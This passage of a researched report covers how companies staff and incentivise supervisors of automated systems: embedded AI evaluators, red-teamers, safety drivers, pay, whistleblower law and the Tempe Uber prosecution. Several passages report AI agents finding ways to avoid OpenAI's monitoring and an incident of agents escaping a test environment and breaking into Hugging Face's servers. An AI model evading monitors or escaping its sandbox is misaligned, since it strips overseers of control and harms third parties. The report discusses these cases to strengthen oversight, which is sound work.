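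Anthropic was the first to carry out its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had started work under the new arrangement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six staff have company equipment and office space and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Syzov (2026) of the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues.

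A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a narrower task: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reasonably likens its role to contract work.

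| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Talking to employees | Encouraged | Freely with pre-approved people only | Not among the listed forms of access |
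| Limits on publication | No veto, but Anthropic can remove sensitive information | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, and must confirm what employees said unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

The rule about employees may matter more than the list of models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried engineer would need courage to contact them under this rule. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots, and criticised the lack of access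 to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI must approve each assessor Transluce sends and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Some screening is reasonable, since assessors will see valuable secrets. But a company with this power could reject the assessors it finds most inconvenient and give security as the reason. Publishing the number of people it turned down would discourage this. Transluce already plans to publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

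The evaluator's security needs checking as well. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried and failed to reach internal data in May. METR believes no sensitive information leaked, but an organisation that holds secrets from several rival companies is an obvious target.

Independence is harder to vet than security. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, but it pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate and red-team its models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce is taking no payment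 from OpenAI for its assessment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

Friendships can also compromise an assessor. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its question with a flat no. It quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have to withdraw. This is a good objection, but a strict ban on such ties would exclude many of the people who understand these models best. Evaluators could instead keep staff with close ties to a company off its assessments, and have someone outside the field review their conclusions.

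Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison fairly describes METR's access, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

METR's assessments for Anthropic show how access and openness can conflict. Under older terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked the review but removed nothing from it. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

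The later assessment is still the more valuable of the two, because METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that evidence was missing. The earlier one may lack redactions only because METR had seen little worth hiding. But readers of the later assessment have to take more on trust, so it matters more to them who the assessors are and how the company chose them.

### Motives and mental health

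*Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) reports interviews with 28 people who attacked language models before automated tools were common. Many did it out of curiosity or for fun, and others because of their work, their online community or concern about the technology. They were looking for the models' limits and did not want to harm anyone, and they often built on one another's discoveries.

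These motives suggest that a recruiter should ask what a candidate has tried to break without being paid to. But the study is a poor guide to how people cope with red-teaming as a job. Enthusiasts can choose their targets and stop when they get bored, whereas an employee may have to spend a month checking whether a model will write sexual material about children.

In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue that red-teaming can harm people in ways that content moderation doesn't. A moderator sees abuse that someone else created, but a red-teamer may have to write as an abuser or a suicidal teenager and keep the conversation going for an hour. When a test succeeds, the red-teamer has also helped create the disturbing result. Pendse and colleagues compare the job with acting, therapy and conflict photography, and suggest borrowing practices from them. Actors, for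 instance, have routines for stepping out of a role after a performance, and therapists regularly discuss difficult cases with a supervisor.

The comparison is persuasive, but it doesn't measure how many red-teamers become distressed or whether these remedies help them. Ganguli and colleagues surveyed some of their crowdworkers and found that they mostly enjoyed the task and reported little negative emotion. Those workers could avoid topics they found upsetting, and most made only a few dozen attempts, so their answers are weak evidence of how full-time red-teaming affects people.

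Until there is better evidence, employers should assume that the risk depends mainly on the topic, the hours and how much choice people have. As with escalation reviewers, describing the material honestly before making an offer is better justified than using a resilience questionnaire. Employers can also let staff refuse a topic without explaining why, and rotate people off the most disturbing work.

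Outside experts and crowdworkers are easier to overlook. Someone who works eight hours a year for a developer probably has no access to its counselling service, and a confidentiality agreement may leave them unsure whether they can talk about a bad session with a friend or therapist. The contract should explicitly allow them to discuss how the work affected them and specify with whom.

### What people still do better

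Automated tools can now make far more attempts than any team of people. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 practice challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Only about 5% of participants used automation, and they were probably more skilled to begin with, so the tools may not account for the whole difference. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, successful manual attempts were about five times faster than successful automated ones.

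Automated tools have improved since then, so an employer shouldn't hire people mainly to type variations on known attacks. A candidate who can direct those tools, and notice when they are all trying the same kinds of attack, will usually be more useful.

People are still needed to judge specialist results. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models could recognise hate speech fairly well but were less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Qualified people may become harder to recruit. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) warns that as models become more capable, people will need more knowledge to tell whether an answer is dangerous. For example, a graduate student who could assess a model's chemistry two years ago may not be able to do so now.

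Red-teamers also have to decide what to test. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the software around a weak model can make it outperform a stronger one, as EconoTimes reported. A red-teamer who tests only the model could miss this effect, however many attempts their tools make.

Some of the most important faults are in the company itself. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and they also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the testing began. Uncovering the second problem took someone with access to the company who thought to ask what the monitoring covered, and no cleverly worded prompt would have revealed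 it.

An employer can test for this with a short exercise. The interviewer describes an imaginary product, its safeguards and the team that runs it, then asks what the candidate would test first with only two days available. A good candidate will probably ask questions before answering, such as who reads the alerts at night and which version of the model the safeguards were built for. The interviewer can then say that the launch is on Friday and that the product manager considers the candidate's most serious finding unrealistic. How the candidate responds and what evidence they offer to collect are worth scoring as carefully as the finding.

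## Pay, workload and freedom to stop the system

A supervisor who notices a fault and judges it correctly may still not stop the system if doing so would mean losing a bonus or arguing with a manager. Employers create most of these deterrents, often without meaning to, through pay, targets and the way managers react to interruptions.

### How costs change the threshold

Signal detection theory includes a rule for how strong the evidence of a fault should be before a supervisor intervenes. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) set out the general version in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*. If correct decisions cost nothing, the rule is:

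threshold = (chance that nothing is wrong ÷ chance of a fault) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

At a threshold of 10, the supervisor should intervene only if what they see is at least ten times as likely with a fault as without one. At 0.2, they should intervene even if what they see is up to five times as likely without a fault as with one.

Suppose one moment in every 1,000 contains a fault, making the odds 999 to 1 that nothing is wrong. If a miss does society 5,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for intervening is 999 ÷ 5,000, or about 0.2, and the supervisor should intervene readily. But a safety driver faces all of a manager's irritation at a needless stop, while most of the harm from a miss falls on a pedestrian, even if the driver could lose their job or face prosecution. If a miss is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm for the driver, the threshold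 rises to about 10 and the driver will be reluctant to intervene.

The table shows what each threshold would mean for a driver with a sensitivity of 2.5, like the invented drivers A and B, over 100,000 moments that include 100 faults.

| | Society's costs | Driver's own costs |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.2 | 10 |
| Faults caught | 97 | 63 |
| False alarms | 27,200 | 1,500 |
| Total cost to society, in false alarms | 42,000 | 187,000 |

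The driver is equally perceptive in both columns, so a better screening test wouldn't prevent the 34 misses in the second. Still, few companies could run a trial with 27,200 needless interventions. If a better display raised the driver's sensitivity to 4, a threshold of 0.2 would catch 99 faults with about 5,500 false alarms. Better information reduces both misses and false alarms, whereas complaining about interruptions reduces false alarms but increases misses.

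The general version of the rule also includes rewards for correct decisions. A $50 reward for catching a fault lowers the threshold for stopping the system as much as a $50 penalty for missing one, and a reward for correctly leaving the system alone raises it. A bonus for an uninterrupted shift is especially unwise because it can reward supervisors for missing faults.

People adjust their criterion less than the rule recommends. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026), about 200 people in each condition changed their criterion in response to rewards and expectations, but not by enough. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) reanalyses an experiment in which correctly identifying a high tone earned four times as much as correctly identifying a low one. The ideal criterion was −0.4, with 0 as neutral.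 Healthy participants averaged −0.13, about a third of the ideal adjustment, and people with anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05, slightly in the wrong direction.

Small changes in pay may therefore have little effect, but bad incentives may also do less harm than the formula predicts. If the formula gives a threshold of 10, a driver who moves only a third of the way there from the neutral threshold of 1, on the theory's logarithmic scale, would have a threshold of about 2.

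### What safety drivers earn

Recent US advertisements for safety drivers mostly offer between $23 and $35 an hour. ZipRecruiter's *Autonomous Vehicle Operator* (2026) gave an average of $23.90 for May 2026. The robotaxi company Zoox recruits some testers through an agency, as in Solutions Staffing Team's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Tester* (2026). Self-driving truck companies need people with commercial licences and pay more, as Waabi's *Vehicle Operator (CDL)* shows.

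| Employer and place | Advertised | Hourly pay | Extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro, San Francisco Bay Area | September 2026 | $27, or $28.25 overnight | Weekend premium, possible bonus |
| Tesla, Aurora, Colorado | March 2026 | $22.73 to $43.20, in five grades | 10–15% for afternoons and nights, stock awards |
| Tesla, Fremont, California | December 2025 | $25.25 to $30.60 | 15% for afternoons and nights, stock awards |
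| Tesla, San Francisco | By June 2026 | $25.25 to $34 | 10–15% for afternoons and nights |
| Zoox, through Solutions Staffing Team, Atlanta | June 2026 | From $25 | None stated |
| Waabi, Dallas, for truck drivers | Undated | $31 to $43 | Equity |

Hourly pay is a good basis for this job because drivers earn the same whether or not they take over. Bonuses and mileage targets can undo some of that advantage. Nuro expects its operators to fix problems quickly to meet mileage targets, and it may also pay a bonus based on company and individual performance. Nuro doesn't explicitly link the bonus to mileage, but a driver on a 12-month contract could easily assume it does. If each intervention takes up five minutes of testing at 15 mph, ten of them reduce the total by 12.5 miles. A manager can count those lost miles but not the collisions the interventions prevented. A bonus for general performance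 also has the same weakness as the award Uber gave the driver in the Tempe crash, because a manager can't see where a driver is looking.

Nuro's operators occasionally carry the chief executive or investors as passengers, and a needless stop is most embarrassing in front of them. If it feels ten times as bad as usual, the driver's threshold for stopping rises from 10 to 100. The company could reduce this pressure by telling passengers beforehand that takeovers are normal and that it wants drivers to make them.

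Shift premiums compensate people for unpleasant hours but don't make them more alert. On a wage of $25.25 an hour, Tesla's 15% premium adds $3.79, about three times Nuro's overnight premium of $1.25. A generous premium is fair, but it might attract people who need the money more than people who cope well with nights. The employer should pay for the whole shift, including the premium, when a driver reports being too tired to continue.

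Tesla's stock awards give drivers a small financial incentive to make the car look good. One takeover will hardly affect the share price, so the incentive probably matters little. It matters more for an in-house red-teamer with valuable equity, whose finding could delay the release of an important model.

Workload is a separate problem from reluctance to intervene, because a driver who is tired or busy typing may miss a fault no matter how much the employer would pay them to report it. Nuro describes sitting for three to four hours at a time, for up to eight hours a day, while AVSC recommends a break about every two hours. One agency advertisement on ZipRecruiter required a typing speed of 45 words a minute, which suggests that its drivers have a lot to write down in addition to watching the road.

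California no longer makes companies report every time a driver switches off self-driving mode, but managers can recreate the pressure to avoid takeovers by ranking drivers or teams by miles per takeover. Managers should instead ask engineers to review takeovers and use the results to assess the car.

### Targets and bounties in the other jobs

Paying visual observers per completed flight gives them a reason not to warn the pilot when they have doubts about an aircraft. Paying them by the day avoids this. Flight coordinators face the same pressure on a larger scale, because grounding 20 drones delays 20 deliveries. Customers will certainly complain about the delays, but the coordinator may never know whether grounding the drones prevented a crash.

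Information can offset this pressure. If an approaching storm raises the chance of a fault from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the odds that nothing is wrong fall from 999 to 1 to 49 to 1. A coordinator who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm should then lower the threshold from about 10 to about 0.5. A clear weather warning could therefore make the coordinator more willing to intervene than a modest bonus would.

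A quota discourages escalation reviewers from working carefully. A reviewer with 240 cases in eight hours has two minutes for each, so a post that needs ten minutes of research into local politics uses up the time for five cases. The quickest way to catch up is to accept whatever the software proposed.

A less obvious flaw of simple accuracy scores is that they count every error equally, which sets the cost ratio in the formula to 1. If one case in 100 is a real threat, the threshold that maximises accuracy is 99, and a reviewer who dismissed every case would score 99%. Counting a missed threat as 50 errors would lower the threshold to about 2. The employer would still have to defend the number 50, but it is a better judgment than the equal weighting built into a simple score.

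Bounties give red-teamers the opposite incentive. Someone who sends a false report loses only the time spent writing it, so a company that paid for every report would receive many weak ones. Companies usually pay only for confirmed findings, which reduces the problem, but they still have to decide which faults deserve money.

In its 2025 programme on biological risks, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single attack that got past its safeguards on all ten test questions. The first team to do this with several attacks could win $10,000, and OpenAI might pay smaller amounts for partial success. These prizes make sense for finding the most dangerous failure. But someone who noticed the model giving bad medical advice would have no reason to document it, and someone who had beaten nine questions might keep quiet while working on the tenth.

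The expected pay can also be poor. A red-teamer with a 1% chance of winning $25,000 earns $250 on average. If the attempt takes 20 hours, that is $12.50 an hour, less than half of what Nuro pays a driver. Bounties are therefore reasonable for attracting people who enjoy hard puzzles. For dull, systematic checks, an employer should pay by the hour and reward a clear record of what the red-teamer tried, including attacks that failed.

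### Whether payment and accountability improve vigilance

In experiments, payment makes people more accurate overall but doesn't reliably stop them from getting worse over time. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*. Participants watched photographs fade into one another about every 0.8 seconds for ten minutes. They had to press a button for each city and avoid pressing it for mountains, which made up a tenth of the pictures.

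Participants started with $18. In one version of the task, they lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain. In the other, they would lose all $18 if they pressed for one specially marked mountain, which they believed could appear at any time. In both versions, participants were more accurate than an earlier group the researchers had tested without a reward. The difference in payment accounted for 13% to 28% of the variation in accuracy (η² of .13 to .28), which psychologists generally call a medium to large effect.

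With small losses, accuracy declined over the ten minutes about as fast as it had without payment. The threat of one large loss removed the decline in all three experiments in which people had already practised the task for ten minutes. Among people who did the large-loss version first, accuracy declined in one experiment but not in another. Each group had only 17 or 18 people, so the inconsistency could be partly chance.

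Esterman and colleagues suggest that people facing small losses let their minds wander as the remaining money shrinks, while a constant stake keeps them interested. They also cite an experiment in which performance recovered after two hours once researchers offered a reward, so at least some of the lost attention was still available.

This is hard to apply to a test car. Safety drivers already risk losing far more than $18 on every shift, and that hasn't kept all of them attentive, presumably because months of experience teach them to expect nothing to happen. A modest bonus for catching injected faults might work better, since drivers would know that a fault could come on any shift. But a ten-minute task can't show that the effect would last for months.

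Docking a supervisor's pay for misses would be a bad idea, even though penalties may motivate people more than bonuses do. In one experiment in *Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains* (2020), 30 students responded to about 80 randomly timed signals in each ten-minute run, sometimes to gain money and sometimes to avoid losing it, and losses had the stronger effect. But employers often learn about a near miss only because the supervisor reports it, and a fine gives the supervisor a reason to keep it secret.

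Telling people that they are responsible for a decision isn't enough to make them check an AI system's recommendations more. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people choose job applicants with the help of an AI system that made mistakes. Warning people about possible errors made them check its recommendations more, but telling them they were responsible did not. People who checked more also chose better applicants.

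Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study in which holding people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions did reduce uncritical reliance on automation. This kind of accountability may have felt more real than a general reminder of responsibility. In another simulator study they cite, two-person crews relied on automation as uncritically as individuals did. A second person in a test car may therefore be better at deterring phone use than at catching the car's mistakes, unless the two have clearly separate things to watch.

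The warning about errors probably worked because it made people think errors were more likely. In the payoff formula, this lowers the odds that nothing is wrong. A daily briefing on recent failures has the same effect and costs much less than a bonus.

### Employees and contractors

A third of the vehicle-operator vacancies that ZipRecruiter counted in May 2026 were for contract work. Companies running trials like contractors because a trial may last only a year and the number of supervisors it needs can change quickly. Nuro compromises by offering 12-month temporary jobs with full benefits.

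Contractors have more reason than employees to avoid annoying the operator, because it can often end their assignment without formally dismissing them. The agency may not object, because the operator is its customer. Contractors may also miss the software briefings and have no access to the company's system for reporting concerns. But they rarely own shares in the operator and may care less whether the product launches on time.

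Most private-sector employees in the United States can also lose their jobs without a stated reason, so employment alone doesn't give a supervisor much security. There is little direct evidence on whether employees intervene more readily than contractors. It makes sense to give both the same briefings, reporting channels and right to stop the system, and to pay contractors for the rest of their assignment if the operator removes them soon after an intervention.

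### The authority to stop

Stop authority is the right to halt the system without asking permission. Safety drivers can physically stop the car with the brake pedal, but they may not feel free to use it. The other supervisors depend more on written rules. A remote pilot should act on an observer's warning at once and discuss it afterwards. A reviewer who believes someone is in danger needs a way to reach a decision-maker other than the manager who said no. For red-teamers, the rule could be that a serious finding blocks a release until a named executive accepts the risk in writing.

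Managers can easily undermine this authority when they review interventions. In the example with 100,000 moments, a driver who followed society's threshold perfectly would make about 27,300 interventions, and more than 99% of them would be unnecessary. A manager who judged each one by whether the car would have crashed would criticise the driver almost every time for doing the right thing. The fair test is whether the intervention was reasonable given what the driver could see.

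Supervisors will also notice what happens to the first colleague who stops an important demonstration. If that person gets worse shifts the next month, a written promise will do little to reassure the others.

### Protection from retaliation

US law protects supervisors unevenly. Whistleblowers Blog's *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* pointed out in 2025 that federal law has no whistleblower protection specifically for AI workers comparable to the rules for nuclear and airline safety. A 2012 federal law does protect employees of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships who report safety defects. This may help a driver employed by Tesla but not one employed by a staffing agency.

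The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of the gap. It would protect people who report legal violations or a failure to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). The second category matters because earlier disclosures often concerned conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal, as supporters wrote in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

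The bill would cover independent contractors as well as employees, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Workers would complain to the Department of Labor first and could sue in federal court if it didn't act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employers couldn't use a contract to remove these rights (congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). But in June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still showed the bill with the Senate committee that received it in May 2025.

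California has gone further for a small group of workers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models. It covers reports of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for making them. An in-house red-teamer might well qualify, but a crowdworker probably wouldn't.

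A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. Chan (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't explain exactly what the three had done.

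The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers also feared that the communications about their dismissals had discouraged people inside the company from disagreeing openly about safety.

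Outsiders can't tell from the public statements which account is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer. Either way, colleagues who don't know which disclosures were allowed may now think it riskier to speak to an evaluator. The federal bill might not have helped either, since Whistleblowers Blog describes it as protecting reports to regulators or supervisors, and METR is a private nonprofit.

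An employer can reduce this uncertainty by listing in advance what staff may share with each outside evaluator and whom to ask when they are unsure. It can also require someone outside the supervisor's management chain to review any dismissal that follows a safety report. That person should see the evidence before the company dismisses anyone, because even a fair review afterwards won't quickly undo the effect on colleagues.

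### Terms an employer could adopt

The evidence for these terms varies widely, and none of it comes from a controlled test in a real trial deployment.

| Term | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A briefing before each shift on recent and suspected failures | Fairly good: warnings about errors increased checking in the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues |
| Pay by the hour or day, with no bonus for mileage, completed flights, cases closed or an on-time release | Moderate: people change their criterion in response to rewards, though less than theory recommends |
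| A modest bonus for catching injected faults, with needless interventions checked for patterns but not fined | Moderate for overall accuracy in Esterman and colleagues' ten-minute task, mixed for decline over time, untested over months |
| Quality scores that count a serious miss as many errors | Follows from the payoff formula, but the employer has to choose the weight |
| Hourly pay for systematic red-teaming, with bounties reserved for rare, severe faults | Reasoning from incentives only |
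| Full pay for a shift that a supervisor ends because of fatigue | Reasoning from incentives only |
| A written right to stop first and explain later, with reviews based on what the supervisor could see | Follows from the payoff formula, since most justified interventions will be false alarms when faults are rare |
| The same briefings, channels and stop authority for contractors, and pay to the end of the assignment after a disputed removal | Little direct evidence, but it removes an obvious reason to stay silent |
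| A list of what staff may tell outside evaluators, and independent review before any dismissal that follows a safety report | The OpenAI dispute illustrates the need but can't show that these measures would work |

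## Who is liable when a supervisor fails

Even a well-paid supervisor with a clear right to stop the system will miss some faults, and some of those faults will injure people. Prosecutors, victims and regulators can then bring separate cases, often against different defendants.

| Kind of liability | Usual defendant | What the other side must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | The supervisor, more rarely the company or a manager | The defendant committed every element of the offence, beyond reasonable doubt |
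| Civil negligence | Anyone involved | The defendant owed the victim reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the harm |
| Employer's vicarious liability | The company | An employee's negligence in the course of the job caused the harm |
| Negligent hiring | The company | The employer knew or should have known that the person was unfit for the job, and this unfitness caused the harm |
| Product liability | The manufacturer or seller | A defect in the product caused the harm, often with no need to show carelessness |
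| Regulatory penalty | The permit holder, sometimes a licensed individual | The defendant broke a rule or permit condition, often whether or not anyone was hurt |

Victims mostly sue the company because it has more money than a driver earning $27 an hour. Under vicarious liability, they also don't have to prove that the company itself was careless. This liability generally covers employees but not independent contractors, so an operator that hires through an agency may argue that somebody else is responsible. Courts tend to look at who controlled the work, so an operator that sets the route, the shifts and the rules for taking over will find that argument hard to win.

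Product liability law is hard to apply to trials. In the United States, strict product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute a product, and a company testing its own prototype may not have sold it to anyone. The victim may then have to prove that the company designed the prototype negligently. A new EU directive, which covers products marketed after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it generally exempts a manufacturer that has neither marketed the product nor put it into service. A robotaxi that carries the public is probably in service, even if the rides are free.

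### The Tempe prosecution

Uber settled privately with the family of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian its test car killed, about two weeks after the crash, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty* (2020). As a result, no civil court decided how far Uber was at fault. Wamsley (2019), in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, reported that Herzberg's husband and daughter also sued the city, alleging that it had designed a brick path at the site for people to cross there.

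Prosecutors in Yavapai County reviewed the case against Uber because those in neighbouring Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had a potential conflict of interest. In March 2019, Yavapai's county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no further reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. The NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's poor oversight of drivers eight months later. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Wamsley that the decision not to charge Uber didn't exonerate the company and might not reveal much about developers' liability in future crashes.

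Prosecutors could still have charged individual managers, but they charged only the driver, Rafaela Vasquez. In August 2020, a grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide, which carried a minimum of one year in prison, according to ABC15. She pleaded not guilty. To convict her, prosecutors would have had to prove a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness.

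A detective told the grand jury that Vasquez had looked towards her right knee at least 166 times and had been watching a television show there. In *Demand For Dismissal*, her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), replied that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat and that she was only listening to it. They wrote that the phone near her knee was a work phone, which Uber required her to monitor for messages. If they were right, Uber had given her a reason to look down. Their claim is hard to reconcile with Uber's ban on handling any phone while operating a test car, but companies do sometimes expect staff to break their written rules. No jury ever decided between the two accounts.

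The lawyers' other main argument was about the standard of care. In a *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, they objected that prosecutors had let the grand jury compare Vasquez with the driver of an ordinary car rather than with another person employed to monitor a self-driving one.

The choice of comparison matters because an ordinary driver who looks down for six seconds is plainly careless, whereas automation complacency makes such lapses common among monitors. But a common lapse can still be unreasonable, and someone whose only task is to watch the road has less excuse for not watching it. Comparing Vasquez with a reasonable monitor therefore might not have helped her. Prosecutor Tiffany Brady later told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", according to Newsday (2023).

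Kratter and Morrison also argued that Vasquez's conduct "barely cracked NTSB's top ten concerns", because it came ninth and tenth in a list of 19 findings. This argument is weak because the NTSB evidently didn't order its findings by blame; the second is that the emergency services responded well. The NTSB's conclusion that Uber had failed to control automation complacency was much better evidence for the defence.

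In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone. The court could reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

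### When the hiring itself is negligent

Newsday reported from court records that, before Uber hired her, Vasquez had spent more than four years in prison for attempted armed robbery and making false statements to obtain unemployment benefits. This probably isn't a clear case of negligent hiring, because a claimant would have to show that these convictions made her unfit to watch the road and that this unfitness caused the crash. The robbery conviction would be far more relevant if the harm had been the robbery of a passenger.

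Negligent supervision would have been a stronger claim. It depends on what the employer knew or should have discovered after hiring someone. Uber already knew that some of its drivers used their phones, yet it rarely checked its video of the drivers.

American courts sometimes judge whether a precaution was necessary with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

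cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a death counts as a loss of $13 million, close to the value US transport officials use, and a second person in the car costs $30 an hour and prevents half of the fatal crashes. The formula then requires the second person if lone drivers would have a fatal crash more than once in about 217,000 hours ($13 million × ½ ÷ $30). If a manager paid $40 an hour instead spent three minutes checking video from each eight-hour shift, this would cost 25 cents per hour of driving. Even if the checks prevented only a tenth of the fatal crashes, they would be worthwhile if those crashes happened more than once in 5.2 million hours.

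These figures are invented, and juries rarely make such calculations, but they show why an employer will struggle to excuse a failure to use cameras it has already installed. The task analysis and test results that help an employer answer a rejected applicant would also help it defend its hiring here. An employer should also avoid adopting standards it won't follow. A company that promised to apply AVSC's rule on felonies and then ignored it would give a claimant useful evidence.

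### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person operating it can take the blame despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the instrument the operators relied on gave misleading readings. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

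Elish finds a more general cause in how US regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed, although decades of research show that people are bad at sudden handovers. An operator that requires a safety driver to take over "whenever necessary" creates the same problem, because any crash then counts as the driver's failure.

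Operators are not always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. Technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and the public learned of the accidents only after months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of being blamed right after a highly publicised accident. In Tempe, the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

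The Tempe case fits the theory only partly. Vasquez was the only person criminally convicted, although Uber made several of the dangerous decisions. But the theory applies to people with limited control, and Vasquez had a working brake pedal. The NTSB found that she probably would have had enough time to use it if she had been watching. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, were watching their instruments and still misunderstood what was happening. Elish also writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, so her argument doesn't imply that Vasquez should have gone free.

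Liability can also make supervisors more careful. A driver who knows that neglect could lead to prosecution has a stronger reason to put a phone away before setting off. The threat of prosecution works much less well against the vigilance decrement, because drivers don't choose to lose attention in the second hour of a shift. Like docking pay for misses, it can also discourage drivers from reporting near misses.

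It therefore makes sense to hold supervisors responsible for neglect they choose, and employers for lapses they could have predicted. Blaming one doesn't require blaming the other less. Prosecuting Vasquez didn't rule out charging Uber as well, and a civil court can hold both a company and its employee liable for the same death.

### How national laws divide responsibility

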